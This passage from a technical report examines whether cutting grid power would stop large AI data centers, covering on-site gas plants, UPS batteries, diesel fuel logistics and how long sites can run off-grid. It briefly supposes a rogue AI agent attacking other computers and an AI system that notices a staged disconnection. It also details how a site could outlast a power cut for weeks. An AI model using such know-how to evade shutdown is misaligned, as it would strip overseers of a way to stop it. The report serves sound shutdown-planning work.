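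Federal surveys can miss the power plants and backup generators an official would want to find. The Energy Information Administration, or EIA, surveys generating plants of 1 MW and above, but an existing plant only has to respond if it connects to the public grid, so a large off-grid plant can be missing. Backup generators are often missing too, because owners report them inconsistently, according to *EIA seeks extension for state level generator air permit inventory*. In February 2026 the agency began collecting lists of generator permits from the states under a six-month emergency approval, with no public comment beforehand, as the Maine Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states noted in a joint submission. The EIA then sought to extend the collection for three years. It could become the closest thing to a national list, though it would have the same weaknesses as the permits.

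Interconnection filings, the requests that companies make for grid power, are useful mainly for the import limit. A 1,000 MW data center with a limit of 250 MW must get at least 750 MW from its own plant at full load. But a site whose import limit covers its full load may also have a plant that can do so. The filings also include many projects that nobody will build. By November 2025, large customers had asked to connect about 226 GW (226,000 MW) to the Texas grid, nearly four times as much as at the end of 2024.

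A pipeline on a map shows only that gas passes nearby. A plant needs firm gas supply, meaning pipeline capacity that the customer is entitled to by contract at all times. The pipeline company can cut off interruptible supply when the line is short of capacity. A firm contract sets a maximum daily quantity, which an analyst can convert into power. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has contracted to bring 150 million cubic feet a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, enough for about 750 MW of the engines on order there. The pending air permit covers 5,230 MW. Unless the developer signs more gas contracts, an analyst who relied on the permit would overstate the plant's power about sevenfold.

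Checking who buys the gas also helps. A new pipeline in Louisiana will supply power plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, but the utility Entergy buys the gas and delivers the electricity over the grid. Those plants are not behind Meta's meter, so disconnecting the campus from the grid would cut it off from them.

An equipment order is stronger evidence than a permit because the buyer has usually paid a deposit. *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's February 2026 count, found specific equipment deals at about two thirds of the projects. But an order doesn't settle where the machine will go, because some buyers order turbines without a site and hope to resell them. Holbrook and colleagues cite a delivery slot that sold for 16 percent more than its original price.

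Analysts can use satellite images to check what equipment has reached a site. In May 2026 Thomas could count 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase of a plant in New Albany, Ohio. Cleanview's images also cover a plant in West Jordan, Utah, that is among the largest of its kind in operation and has had almost no press coverage. But satellite images don't show how the engines connect to the data halls or how much fuel is in the tanks.

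Thermal imaging, which Scher and Thiergart suggested for data centers, could also help find generators, since a hot exhaust suggests that a machine is running. A standby diesel generator would look cold even if it were ready to start, so an analyst who relied on thermal images might find the on-site primary power and miss the backup.

An official with the legal power to demand documents should ask for the site's one-line diagram, a drawing of how power flows from each source to each hall. Tests of the control system are just as valuable, because they are the best evidence of whether the plant can keep the site running when it is disconnected from the grid. Occam Edge searched public sources through July 2026 for such tests, battery specifications and calculations of what happens when the largest generator fails, and found none for the 12 projects it follows.

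### How many sites have their own plants

On-site primary power was rare at the start of 2026. The research firm BloombergNEF found just 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating at data centers worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). In June, Thomas also found 2 GW, but in the United States alone. Four projects made up that total, and xAI's sites near Memphis accounted for three quarters of it.

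The newest count is more than twice as high. Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Developers had announced more than 115 GW in all.

The operating on-site plants come to about 8 percent of the 64.4 GW that S&P Global estimates the grid supplied to US data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, in 2025. Measures of energy use suggest a larger share. Data centers use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), and 5.9 percent according to BloombergNEF figures in Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. The country uses roughly 490 GW on average, so data centers would average about 20 to 29 GW. If the on-site plants delivered 3 GW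 on average, they would supply 10 to 15 percent of what data centers use.

By any of these measures, most US data centers still depend on the grid for their normal power supply, but the exceptions include some of the largest AI clusters.

Estimates of the generating capacity planned for data centers range from about 10 GW to 189 GW, mostly because they include different kinds of plants. The highest, from the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, includes any gas plant built mainly to serve data centers, on either side of the meter (Martos, 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). BloombergNEF's August list, which *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) used to estimate emissions, covers only on-site plants. Occam Edge has the shortest list because it includes only campuses where on-site generation is the main supply.

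*Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026), from the energy data company Enverus, estimates how much new data center load on-site generation will serve from 2026 to 2030. It does not list plants. SemiAnalysis counts binding equipment orders but not announcements.

| Figures from | What they cover | Operating | Under construction or on order | Total planned or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
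| BloombergNEF, in Bloomberg Law, March | On-site gas, worldwide | 2 GW | 7.5 GW under construction | 114 GW |
| Cleanview, in Thomas, June | Behind-the-meter generation, US | 2 GW | 1.1 GW under construction | about 90 GW |
| Occam Edge, July | 12 US campuses with on-site primary power | Not verifiable | Not given | 10.6 GW |
| BloombergNEF, in Day and Chediak, August | 99 proposed on-site gas plants, US | Not given | Not given | 126 GW |
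| Enverus, in Haubert, August | New data center load served on site, US, 2026–2030 | Not given | Not given | 22.5 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, in Martos, August | Gas plants mainly for data centers, US | Not given | 16.9 GW under construction | 189 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, in Holbrook and colleagues, September | On-site power for AI computing | about 3 GW of computers by year-end | 75 GW on order | Not given |
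| Cleanview, in Newsroom America, November | Behind-the-meter gas, US | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW under construction | over 115 GW |

SemiAnalysis and Cleanview disagree partly because SemiAnalysis measures operating capacity by the computers it powers, while Cleanview measures it by the generators. At the Abilene ratio of 1.34, 3 GW of computers would need about 4 GW of generators, which is not far from Cleanview's 4.9 GW.

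Cleanview's construction figures are harder to reconcile. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, but the October figure of 15.8 GW is about 14 times the June figure. The June study also gave a broader total of 7.8 GW, which counted projects where work on any part of the data center had begun, and Cleanview has since started tracking each generating unit separately. A change in definition probably explains much of the jump.

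### Will developers build the rest?

Sceptics expect that much of the announced capacity will never be built. Energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that on-site generation is "a flimsy way to deploy AI". Martos, quoted in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026), thinks it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance. More than half of the data center projects in the Global Energy Monitor count have no turbine or engine maker listed, and nearly a quarter have no starting year.

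About 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have ended up operating, according to Thomas in an Axios passage reproduced in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, about 35 GW of Cleanview's 115 GW would end up operating. That is close to Enverus' separate forecast that industrial sites, mostly data centers, will need 31.6 GW of on-site generation by 2030.

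Some projects have stalled or fallen behind schedule. Fermi America described its Project Matador in Texas, planned for up to 17 GW, as under construction on its website. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable activity there for months, because the company had no tenant and so couldn't raise the money. Project Jupiter's gas pipeline missed its August 2026 deadline, and the builder did not yet have an approved route.

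The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that veteran energy developers consider key engineering problems unsolved, and that gas plants are typically down for a third of the year or more. That downtime matters less at a site with dozens of small engines, because staff can service them in turn.

SemiAnalysis replies by citing its figure of 75 GW in binding orders, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Its analysts also argue that high costs won't deter AI companies. They estimate that a power plant for 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion, while selling access to models on those computers could bring in $100 billion a year. At that rate, revenue would cover the cost of the plant in under three weeks.

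This is a good answer to the claim that on-site power is too expensive, but it doesn't help a developer who can't get a permit or a pipeline. The orders also can't all be for gas turbines. S&P Global counted 51 GW of gas turbine orders in 2025 and 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and utilities compete for the same machines. The SemiAnalysis total is plausible only if engines and fuel cells make up much of it, which fits the shift toward engines that both SemiAnalysis and Global Energy Monitor describe. If a project fails but its order survives, the equipment may end up powering something other than a data center, such as a factory.

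Recent growth counts against the strongest sceptics. In June, Thomas expected about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. Cleanview's figure of 4.9 GW is close to the low end of the 2027 range a year early, though part of the increase may come from its new method.

Most of the organizations that publish these counts have a commercial interest in the results. Cleanview, SemiAnalysis, Enverus, BloombergNEF and S&P Global all sell data or research to the industry and its investors, so they benefit if the market looks large and hard to follow. Occam Edge analyzes infrastructure risk, so it benefits if investors worry. This is a reason to check their forecasts against each other, though Cleanview's findings on Fermi America show that a data seller can also challenge an inflated claim. Global Energy Monitor has no data business of this kind, but its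 count is the least selective.

### When bridge power stays as backup

Many of these plants provide bridge power, which is on-site generation that a company uses until it gets a grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues call this the most popular approach. Once the connection is working, the owner may sell the generators, move them to another site, export their power or keep them as backup. xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, ran off-grid at first and now has a grid connection.

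A site is easier to halt before it is connected to the grid, because stopping its gas leaves it with only batteries and any diesel. Once connected, it can resemble the plant-led site with full import, where either the grid or the on-site plant can carry the whole load. An official would then need to stop both the grid power and the gas, which usually come from separate companies.

Thomas points out that gas generators that stay as backup can replace the usual diesel generators. This also changes how long the site can run without the grid, because diesel tanks eventually run dry, while gas generators have fuel as long as the pipeline keeps delivering.

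The owners' motive is reliability. Some developers plan for their sites to have power 99 or 99.9 percent of the time without the grid, and expect a grid connection to add a further nine to that figure. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, for example, would cut expected outages from almost nine hours a year to less than one. To achieve that, each supply has to be able to cover for the other, and it will do so whether the other fails by accident or is shut off on an official's order.

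Thomas suggests that the threat of disconnection under Texas's Senate Bill 6 may have added to developers' incentive to build their own generation there.

Data centers that start off the grid may connect to it later, and the timing differs from site to site. At El Paso, Meta plans to run a data center entirely on 366 MW of gas generators for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect them to its system. At Bowling Green, the Williams plant will start off-grid, but it is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Meta has told local officials that it will pay for new transmission lines. An inspector who visited either site in its first year would find no grid supply to cut. The inventory from that visit would be out of date as soon as the utility switched on the connection, so the utility should have to notify whoever keeps the inventory.

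## The first minutes: batteries and the switch to backup

When a utility disconnects a data center, the equipment inside responds as it would to an accidental outage. At a site with full backup, batteries automatically take over at once, followed by generators, usually within half a minute. AI chips without backup stop computing almost immediately.

### From voltage sag to running generators

Watson (2025), writing in *Data Centers* for Eaton, a manufacturer of uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), explains that computers tolerate low voltage for at most one cycle of alternating current, or about 17 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. A typical Eaton UPS can draw its full load from the grid until the voltage is 15 percent below normal. Between 15 and 30 percent below, it may add battery power. If the voltage falls further, the UPS stops drawing from the grid and runs the computers on its batteries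 alone. A grid disconnection takes the voltage to zero, so the UPS goes straight to batteries.

Power to the computers may be interrupted very briefly, depending on the type of UPS. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of evidence on how data centers respond to grid faults, describes the main types. A double-conversion UPS always sits between the grid and the computers, so their power isn't interrupted. Some UPS systems have an "eco mode" that saves energy by passing grid power straight through, and these take over within a few milliseconds when the grid fails. Batteries in the racks can power the computers for tens of seconds.

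The generators start next. Operators usually delay them by 3 to 5 seconds so that they don't start at every flicker, and full power arrives 10 to 15 seconds after the outage, according to Mission Critical Magazine. Schneider Electric's *Design considerations for the deployment of UPS systems in data centers* (2020) gives a typical range of 10 to 20 seconds for the generators to start and take the load.

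Generators that feed a shared circuit take longer because each one must synchronize with the others, matching the timing of their alternating current, before it connects. According to an HFM Magazine article about hospitals, this can take more than 30 seconds for each successive generator. At that rate, connecting ten more generators would take at least five minutes. The design that Challa and colleagues describe largely avoids this delay by giving each power pod its own generator and transfer switch.

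Once a generator is running steadily, the transfer switch connects the pod to it. The UPS then moves the load off the batteries gradually, because an engine can stall if it takes on a large load all at once. Eaton's default for this step is 5 to 10 seconds.

Cooling often can't run until the generators start. If they are slow to start, the chips may overheat and slow down or shut off before the batteries are empty.

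### How long the UPS batteries last

Battery runtime is usable stored energy divided by load, so carrying 100 MW for five minutes (one twelfth of an hour) takes about 8.3 MWh. Challa and colleagues count 160 UPS modules for 100 MW of computers, so each would need about 52 kWh, roughly the capacity of a small electric car's battery. Batteries lose capacity as they age, so designers have to install more than this to be sure of five minutes. A site that duplicates its whole power path may have twice as much battery capacity and could run for about ten minutes.

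Five minutes of battery runtime is a common choice for new data centers. The consultant jasonagee reports in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* that the norm was 30 minutes in 2010 and that sites now range from about 1 minute to 30. The main industry standards require the batteries to carry the load until the generators take over, with some margin, but leave the duration to the designer and owner.

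Designers originally chose longer battery runtimes partly because diesel generators sometimes fail to start, and half an hour gave staff a chance to fix one. Better generator controls and the ability to move work to other sites have made short runtimes more acceptable.

If the generators don't start after the grid is disconnected, the data center halts when its batteries run out. Batteries that last five minutes at full load last 20 if the operator reduces the load to a quarter. Either is probably enough time for a training job to save its state.

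### Batteries that run for hours

Some sites also have large batteries outside the UPS, often in rows of containers, that can run the computers for much longer. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of one to four hours. These batteries need a few seconds to take the full load, so the UPS covers the gap. Supplying 100 MW for four hours takes 400 MWh, 48 times as much energy as supplying it for five minutes.

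A large battery can replace backup generators. Uptime Institute, which advises data center owners on reliability, gives the example of Verrus, a Google spin-off whose designs rely on software and batteries instead of generators. Watson says that where the grid is very reliable, some owners want no generators and only 15 to 60 minutes of batteries.

To run a site alone in island operation (disconnected from the grid), a battery must be "grid-forming", meaning that it can set the voltage and frequency itself. Many batteries can't do this because they connect through electronics that follow the grid's voltage and frequency. An inspector should therefore ask which type a site has, as well as how much energy the battery stores.

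A site with only batteries is easier to plan for than one with generators. If neither the grid nor another source can recharge the batteries, their stored energy sets a firm limit on how long the site can run at a given load, whereas generators can run longer if trucks bring more diesel.

### What happened in Northern Virginia

Several grid faults in Northern Virginia have tested the switch to backup on a large scale. In each case, protective equipment disconnected a faulty transmission line within a few hundredths of a second. It then automatically reconnected the line in case the fault had cleared, as it often does after a lightning strike. If the fault remains, each attempt causes another voltage dip across the area.

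The largest event began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's findings and preliminary ones from Dominion. Within 24 seconds after the line first opened, 2,970 MW of data center load left the grid. Another 1,099 MW left 67 seconds later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of the two steps, possibly because some load returned in between. The data centers moved all of their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

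In July 2024, one power line had six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Data centers drawing 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid. Roughly 1,260 MW of that load disconnected at the third voltage dip and didn't return for hours. The load came from about 60 data center connections, ranging from 2 to 85 MW, according to Bauer's *Data Center Event* (2025).

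NERC traced most of the data centers' long absence from the grid to relays that count voltage dips. Repeated dips can mean the grid is unreliable, so a typical relay moves the data center to backup after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until staff switch it back by hand. In 2024 the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Some sites also had rotary UPS systems, in which a flywheel carries the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Staff usually have to switch these back by hand too.

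Cheerla's catalog includes three further events in the same area:

| Date | Load that left the grid | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | About 1,500 MW | About 1,260 MW stayed off for hours |
| February 17, 2025 | About 1,500 MW (PJM) or 1,800 MW (Cheerla) | Not given |
| May 3, 2025 | About 540 MW | In 15 to 20 minutes |
| June 19, 2025 | About 1,300 MW | Much of it in under a minute |
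| July 22, 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Within 30 minutes |

How quickly a data center returns to the grid suggests which equipment carried its load. One that is back in under a minute has probably used only its batteries. One that has switched to generators typically can't reconnect for about 20 to 30 minutes, according to Cheerla, because the engines have a minimum running time.

Operators can also change how their sites respond to voltage dips. Cheerla reports that a site in Ohio stayed on the grid through four dips because its relay counted them differently. Some operators now count only dips that last more than six cycles (a tenth of a second) and take the voltage below 85 percent of normal. None of the 2024 dips lasted that long. These settings matter much less when a site is cut off from the grid, because the voltage doesn't come back and any site with working backup will switch to it.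 They may matter when the authorities restore the supply, since a site could stay on its generators until someone switches it back to the grid.

The 2024 event confirms that the switch to backup works at scale and shows that many sites can run on backup power for hours, but none of the events shows that they could run on it for a day.

They also don't show that every site has full backup. Dominion gives peak loads of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW for the two main data center areas involved in 2026, so the 3,800 MW was roughly 60 percent of their combined peak. The remaining computers may or may not have had backup. Some probably stayed on the grid through the dips, and some may not have been running that morning. Much of the load in these areas serves ordinary internet traffic, which usually has better backup than AI training.

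Measurements at the grid connection can't show whether computers are still running. Cheerla points out that a site can look the same from the grid whether it has moved to backup or its computers have reduced their work. After a disconnection, the utility's meter reads zero in both cases. To confirm a halt, officials would need someone on site, or would at least need to check whether the generators are running.

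### How a sudden loss of load strains the grid

An official who orders a large disconnection also has to consider everyone else on the grid. Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, the plants briefly produce more than customers use, and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

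In July 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024. PJM's operators told power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; NERC's standard allows 30. The utility's equipment and staff also had to lower the voltage. PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, warns in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that such events are harder to absorb when power plants are already running at their minimum output.

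PJM was supplying about 100,000 MW at the time, so it lost 3.8 percent of its load. Disconnecting a 1,000 MW campus would remove about 1 percent, which a grid of that size can clearly absorb. A smaller grid can absorb less. In Ireland, data centers have cut their demand by up to 387 MW after faults, and in one case by 52 percent of all the data center load connected there, according to Cheerla.

The effects on nearby sites may be harder to manage. PJM believes that the second group of data centers disconnected from the grid in 2026 because the voltage rose when the first group disconnected. Cutting off one large campus in a dense area could likewise make its neighbors switch to their generators, or unintentionally shut down a nearby cluster that has no backup.

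A planned disconnection should disturb the grid much less than an accidental one, because the grid operator can lower generation beforehand and the utility can adjust its voltage equipment. If the site has several connections, the utility can open them one after another, but that would take longer, and the first step would alert anyone at the site or an AI system that monitors its power supply. When surprise matters, it seems better to tell the grid operator in advance and open the connections close together. Reconnection needs planning too, since NERC warns that large loads returning without a controlled ramp can disturb the grid again.

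Regulators want data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips. After the July 2026 event, PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said data centers were "disconnecting too early." Since August 2026, Texas has required large electronic loads to stay connected through specified dips and return to at least 90 percent of their previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. In a September draft, PJM (2026) proposed requirements for new computing loads of 50 MW or more. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). However, Utility Dive reports that NERC doesn't expect to set minimum standards for riding through dips until 2027.

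These rules should make accidental transfers rarer. They won't make a grid disconnection more likely to stop a data center, because they govern short disturbances and leave the backup equipment in place.

### AI clusters without full backup

Some AI clusters have no backup to switch to. The clearest public example is Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, where the AI processors rely on a very dependable grid supply instead of a UPS or on-site generation. Microsoft also left out duplicate power paths for these processors, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). It expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year, for the price of a site designed for 99.9 percent.

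This is one of the largest AI sites in operation. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers, estimated in July 2026 that the site had cost $24.1 billion and that its computers could use 636 MW. OpenAI probably uses it to train models.

A grid cut should stop these processors in a fraction of a second, unless the energy storage that Microsoft installed to smooth swings in demand can run them. Microsoft doesn't say how large this storage is or whether it works without the grid. At 636 MW, 10 MWh of storage would last less than a minute, and an hour would take 636 MWh. An official should ask about the storage before relying on an instant halt.

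Evidence about other operators is less specific. Watson says there are two common designs for AI halls, one with a UPS and one that draws power directly from the utility. Uptime Institute reports that some designers are considering less backup to lower costs and speed up construction. Neither source shows how many large clusters have reduced backup, so officials can't assume that an AI site lacks it just because the site is new or trains models.

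### Does backup pay for itself in a training cluster?

Training can tolerate interruptions better than most computing. Customers aren't waiting for an answer, so they are unlikely to notice an outage, as Uptime Institute's *The operational cost of AI training failures* (2025) points out. Developers can restart from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Leaving out the backup also saves money and lets the site open sooner. Because demand for AI computing is so high, opening a few months earlier could be worth far more than avoiding a few outages.

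Full backup for a 1,000 MW site probably costs much more a year than 53 minutes of lost power would, although the argument for backup is that idle AI chips are expensive. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that AI data centers could earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $1.1 million to $1.4 million an hour. At that rate, losing power for 53 minutes a year would cost the site little more than $1 million.

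But the cluster may stay down much longer than the power does. Watson warns that when the voltage sags at a hall without a UPS, some equipment may shut off while the rest keeps running, and recovery can take several days. Three days of lost work would cost the same site about $80 million to $100 million. The longest of the 2024 dips in Virginia lasted 66 milliseconds, but every one was long enough to shut down unprotected computers. The number of interruptions therefore matters more than the total time without power, which an availability figure like 99.99 percent measures. Eaton sells UPS systems, so it has an interest in making this risk look large, but Microsoft's choice of an unusually reliable grid connection suggests that Microsoft takes the risk seriously too.

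*Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a discussion among data center managers who were less optimistic about checkpoints. The managers came from ten organizations, mostly outside the AI industry. They worried that losing an entire site could mean losing the model and starting again. This seems unlikely for a large developer that saves checkpoints often and keeps copies elsewhere. More plausibly, they also worried that a site without spare power equipment may have to shut down or run at reduced capacity for weeks during maintenance.

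As a middle option, a cluster could have a UPS but no generators. The batteries would carry it through brief dips, which are the most common problem, and would give it time to save its work in a longer outage. Watson notes that a UPS cuts power cleanly when its batteries run out, so operators know what state the computers are in. A grid disconnection would halt such a cluster after minutes instead of milliseconds.

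The managers in O'Neil's summary agreed that backup becomes more important once a model is serving customers. This makes cutting the power a less useful way to stop an AI system, because a training run on an isolated cluster is the most likely to be on hardware without backup but is usually the least urgent thing to stop. An agent attacking other computers is more likely to be running at a site built to serve customers, where the generators would start within seconds.

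Owners can also use the same cluster for different purposes. Microsoft designed Fairwater for several kinds of work besides training. A dedicated network connects the Atlanta site to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin and to older clusters, so if the utility cut the power in Atlanta, Microsoft might be able to restart the work at another site from a checkpoint. To stop a particular job, an order would have to cover every site that could take it over, including any with full backup.

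## Hours to days: diesel generators and their fuel

Once generators have taken over from the batteries, a data center can operate until its fuel runs out. Many sites store enough diesel for 12 to 72 hours at full load. An operator can extend this by having trucks bring more fuel or by switching off most of the computers. Switching them off can make two days of fuel last several weeks.

Most data center operators rely on diesel generators for backup, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, say this is because the technology is mature, the generators start quickly, and diesel stores a lot of energy in a small space. Some operators are switching to hydrotreated vegetable oil, which works in the same engines, so an inspector should count it as diesel.

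### How designers size diesel backup

Designers use "N" for the generating capacity a site needs to carry its full load. A site with one spare generator has N+1, and a site that duplicates everything has 2N. Uptime Institute's tier standard rates data centers from I to IV by how well they cope with maintenance and equipment failures. DCD's *Understanding data center tier classifications* explains that Tier I sites need no spares, but Tier II sites need some spare components, which can include a generator.

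The tier standard also requires at least 12 hours of fuel at N capacity, according to Mission Critical. Many owners store more. ABB, an electrical equipment maker, gives a range of 24 to 72 hours, and a trade report republished by BeBeez gives 24 to 48.

Generators also have ratings for how long they should run. Cummins' *Data Center Continuous Ratings* summarizes the international standard, under which a standby rating allows up to 200 hours a year, or just over eight days. A prime rating has no time limit if the load stays at or below 70 percent, and a continuous rating has no time limit even at full load. Uptime Institute requires generators at Tier III and IV sites to be able to carry the N load for an unlimited number of consecutive hours, according to Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV Data Centers* (2013).

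The same generator can have more than one rating. Caterpillar's *3516C Diesel Generator Sets* (2025) lists one model at 2,250 kW for standby use and 2,045 kW for prime use. Running a generator past its rated hours may wear it out sooner or affect the warranty, but the engine doesn't stop at that limit.

The air permit for Amazon's AI campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, covers 234 main diesel generators of 2,750 kW each, or 644 MW in all, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025). Each has its own 6,500-gallon tank. Smaller generators serve the water treatment system and the administration, logistics and security buildings. Amazon has since expanded its plans to 911 generators across two campuses in the town, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*. Amazon also installed two generators that its permit didn't cover, which it called an administrative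 error.

Other large sites have similar fleets. Indiana Public Media's *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (2026) reports that Google has approval for more than 175 generators in Fort Wayne. In Northern Virginia, Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) counts 10,500 diesel generators totaling nearly 27 GW. That is about four times the combined peak load of the two main data center areas there, probably because the count includes many spares and units not yet installed.

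But an AI campus can also have far less diesel capacity than its size suggests. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle will use. The Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* lists only 45 generators, totaling 87 MW. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimated for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, $15 billion would pay for about 400 MW of computers, or more if the $15 billion doesn't include the chips. So the generators can probably power only part of the campus. An official would need to know whether that part includes any AI processors.

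### How much fuel a site burns

Caterpillar's *3516E Diesel Generator Sets* lists a burn rate of 194.3 gallons an hour for a 2,750 kW generator at full output, or about 71 gallons per MWh. Two smaller Caterpillar models burn about 69, so 70 is a reasonable working figure.

A site with a 100 MW load therefore burns 100 × 24 × 70 = 168,000 gallons a day. A large American road tanker carries roughly 8,000 to 9,000 gallons, so replacing that fuel takes about 20 truckloads a day. A 1 GW site burns ten times as much, about 1.7 million gallons a day, and needs about 200 truckloads.

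At New Carlisle, a full 6,500-gallon tank would last 33 hours at Caterpillar's full-load burn rate and about 61 hours at half load, which is how generators might run at a site with 2N backup. Extra generators can add runtime as well as reliability because each has its own fuel.

The New Carlisle permit also covers nine bulk tanks of 12,000 gallons each. They hold only 7 percent as much as the generators' own tanks and would add less than two and a half hours at full output, so counting only the bulk tanks would miss almost all the fuel. Inside Climate News' *Inside the Secretive Deal for a $10 Billion Data Center* reports that a campus Amazon is building in Richmond County, North Carolina, will have 592 emergency generators and one 12,000-gallon tank for each of its 21 buildings. With about 28 generators to a building, each tank would last only about two hours if the generators were the size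 of those in New Carlisle. The generators almost certainly have their own tanks too.

### Why refuelling limits a large site

A bigger tank adds a fixed number of hours, whereas regular deliveries can keep a site running indefinitely. If a site has F gallons in storage, burns B gallons a day and receives D gallons a day, its fuel lasts F ÷ (B − D) days. A 1 GW site needs 200 loads a day. If it starts with 48 hours of fuel and receives 50 loads a day, it would run for 64 hours. With 100 loads a day, it would run for 96 hours.

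Delivering 200 loads a day to one site would be very difficult. If a tanker took an hour to enter, unload and leave, eight or nine unloading points would be busy around the clock. If a round trip to the fuel depot took four hours, the site would need at least 33 tankers. A driver might also have to visit many separate tanks. At full output, each New Carlisle generator burns about 4,700 gallons a day, so one tanker load would supply fewer than two of them for a day.

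Under the same assumptions, a 100 MW site could manage with four tankers and one unloading point, which a regional fuel supplier could plausibly provide. Duke Energy plans to power Amazon's campus in Richmond County with 57 diesel generators for up to a year, until a transmission line is ready, according to Rives and Bennett (2026). North Carolina's environmental regulator issued the final permit in August on condition that the generators power only Amazon's facility (North Carolina DEQ, 2026). If each generator produces about 2.5 MW, running them all at full output would take nearly 30 tanker loads of diesel a day. The companies evidently expect to keep the site supplied for months, though they have had time to plan the deliveries.

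Fuel cost probably wouldn't stop an AI company. At $5 a gallon, diesel for a 100 MW site would cost $840,000 a day. A site of that size would earn about $3 million a day, based on the revenue estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. In April 2026, Uptime Institute reported that conflict in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and 80 percent elsewhere. Even an 80 percent increase would bring the fuel cost to about $1.5 million a day, or about half the estimated revenue.

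Refuelling is much harder when many sites need it at once. If the 3,800 MW of data centers that left the Virginia grid in July 2026 had stayed on diesel for a day, they would have needed about 6.4 million gallons, or some 760 tanker loads. A contract for priority deliveries, which ABB recommends, helps less if every data center in the area has one. But if a government disconnected a single site, the roads would stay open, the fuel depots would keep working and the neighbors would still have grid power, so suppliers could concentrate on that site unless the authorities also stopped the deliveries.

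A site that can't get enough fuel can also cut its power use to match what arrives. Fifty loads of fuel a day would barely extend the runtime of a 1 GW site at full power, but they could run 250 MW of it indefinitely.

### Running part of the cluster for weeks

Cutting off grid power is least effective against a site that switches off most of its chips to save fuel. A 100 MW site with 48 hours of diesel can generate 100 × 48 = 4,800 MWh. If the operator reduces the load to 7 MW, including cooling and other overheads, the fuel lasts 4,800 ÷ 7 = 686 hours, or about 29 days. Three tanker loads every two days would keep the site running at that level indefinitely.

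The fuel wouldn't last quite so long, because an engine burns some fuel just to keep itself turning. Caterpillar's *3516C* (2016) lists a 2,000 kW generator that burns 138 gallons an hour at full output and 44.8 at a quarter of it, so the fuel needed per MWh rises from 69 gallons to about 90. Fifty of these generators could supply a 100 MW site. The table compares the ideal runtime with the runtime if all fifty stay on and share the load equally. The 13-day figure is an estimate that extends Caterpillar's trend below quarter load.

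| Site load | Ideal runtime | Runtime with all fifty generators on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 days | 2 days |
| 50 MW | 4 days | 3.6 days |
| 25 MW | 8 days | 6.2 days |
| 7 MW | 29 days | about 13 days |

Staff could avoid most of this loss by running four generators near full output and turning off the other 46. This would also prevent wet stacking, which Shea describes in notes on standby generators. At very low load, the cylinders don't get hot enough to burn all their fuel, and the unburned fuel can foul the engine.

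Whether four generators are enough depends on the wiring. If all the generators feed a shared circuit, any four can power whichever computers the operator chooses. If each generator feeds only its own power pod, as in the design Challa and colleagues describe, the operator has to move the work to pods whose generators are running.

Separate tanks are a bigger obstacle. Four generators carrying 7 MW would empty their own tanks in a little over two days, while the other 46 tanks stayed full. Staff could pump fuel over from the full tanks, or save the computing work and restart it in four other pods. If they moved the work to a new group of four pods every two days or so, twelve groups could run it for about 27 days. Any network or storage equipment that the whole site shares would need power throughout.

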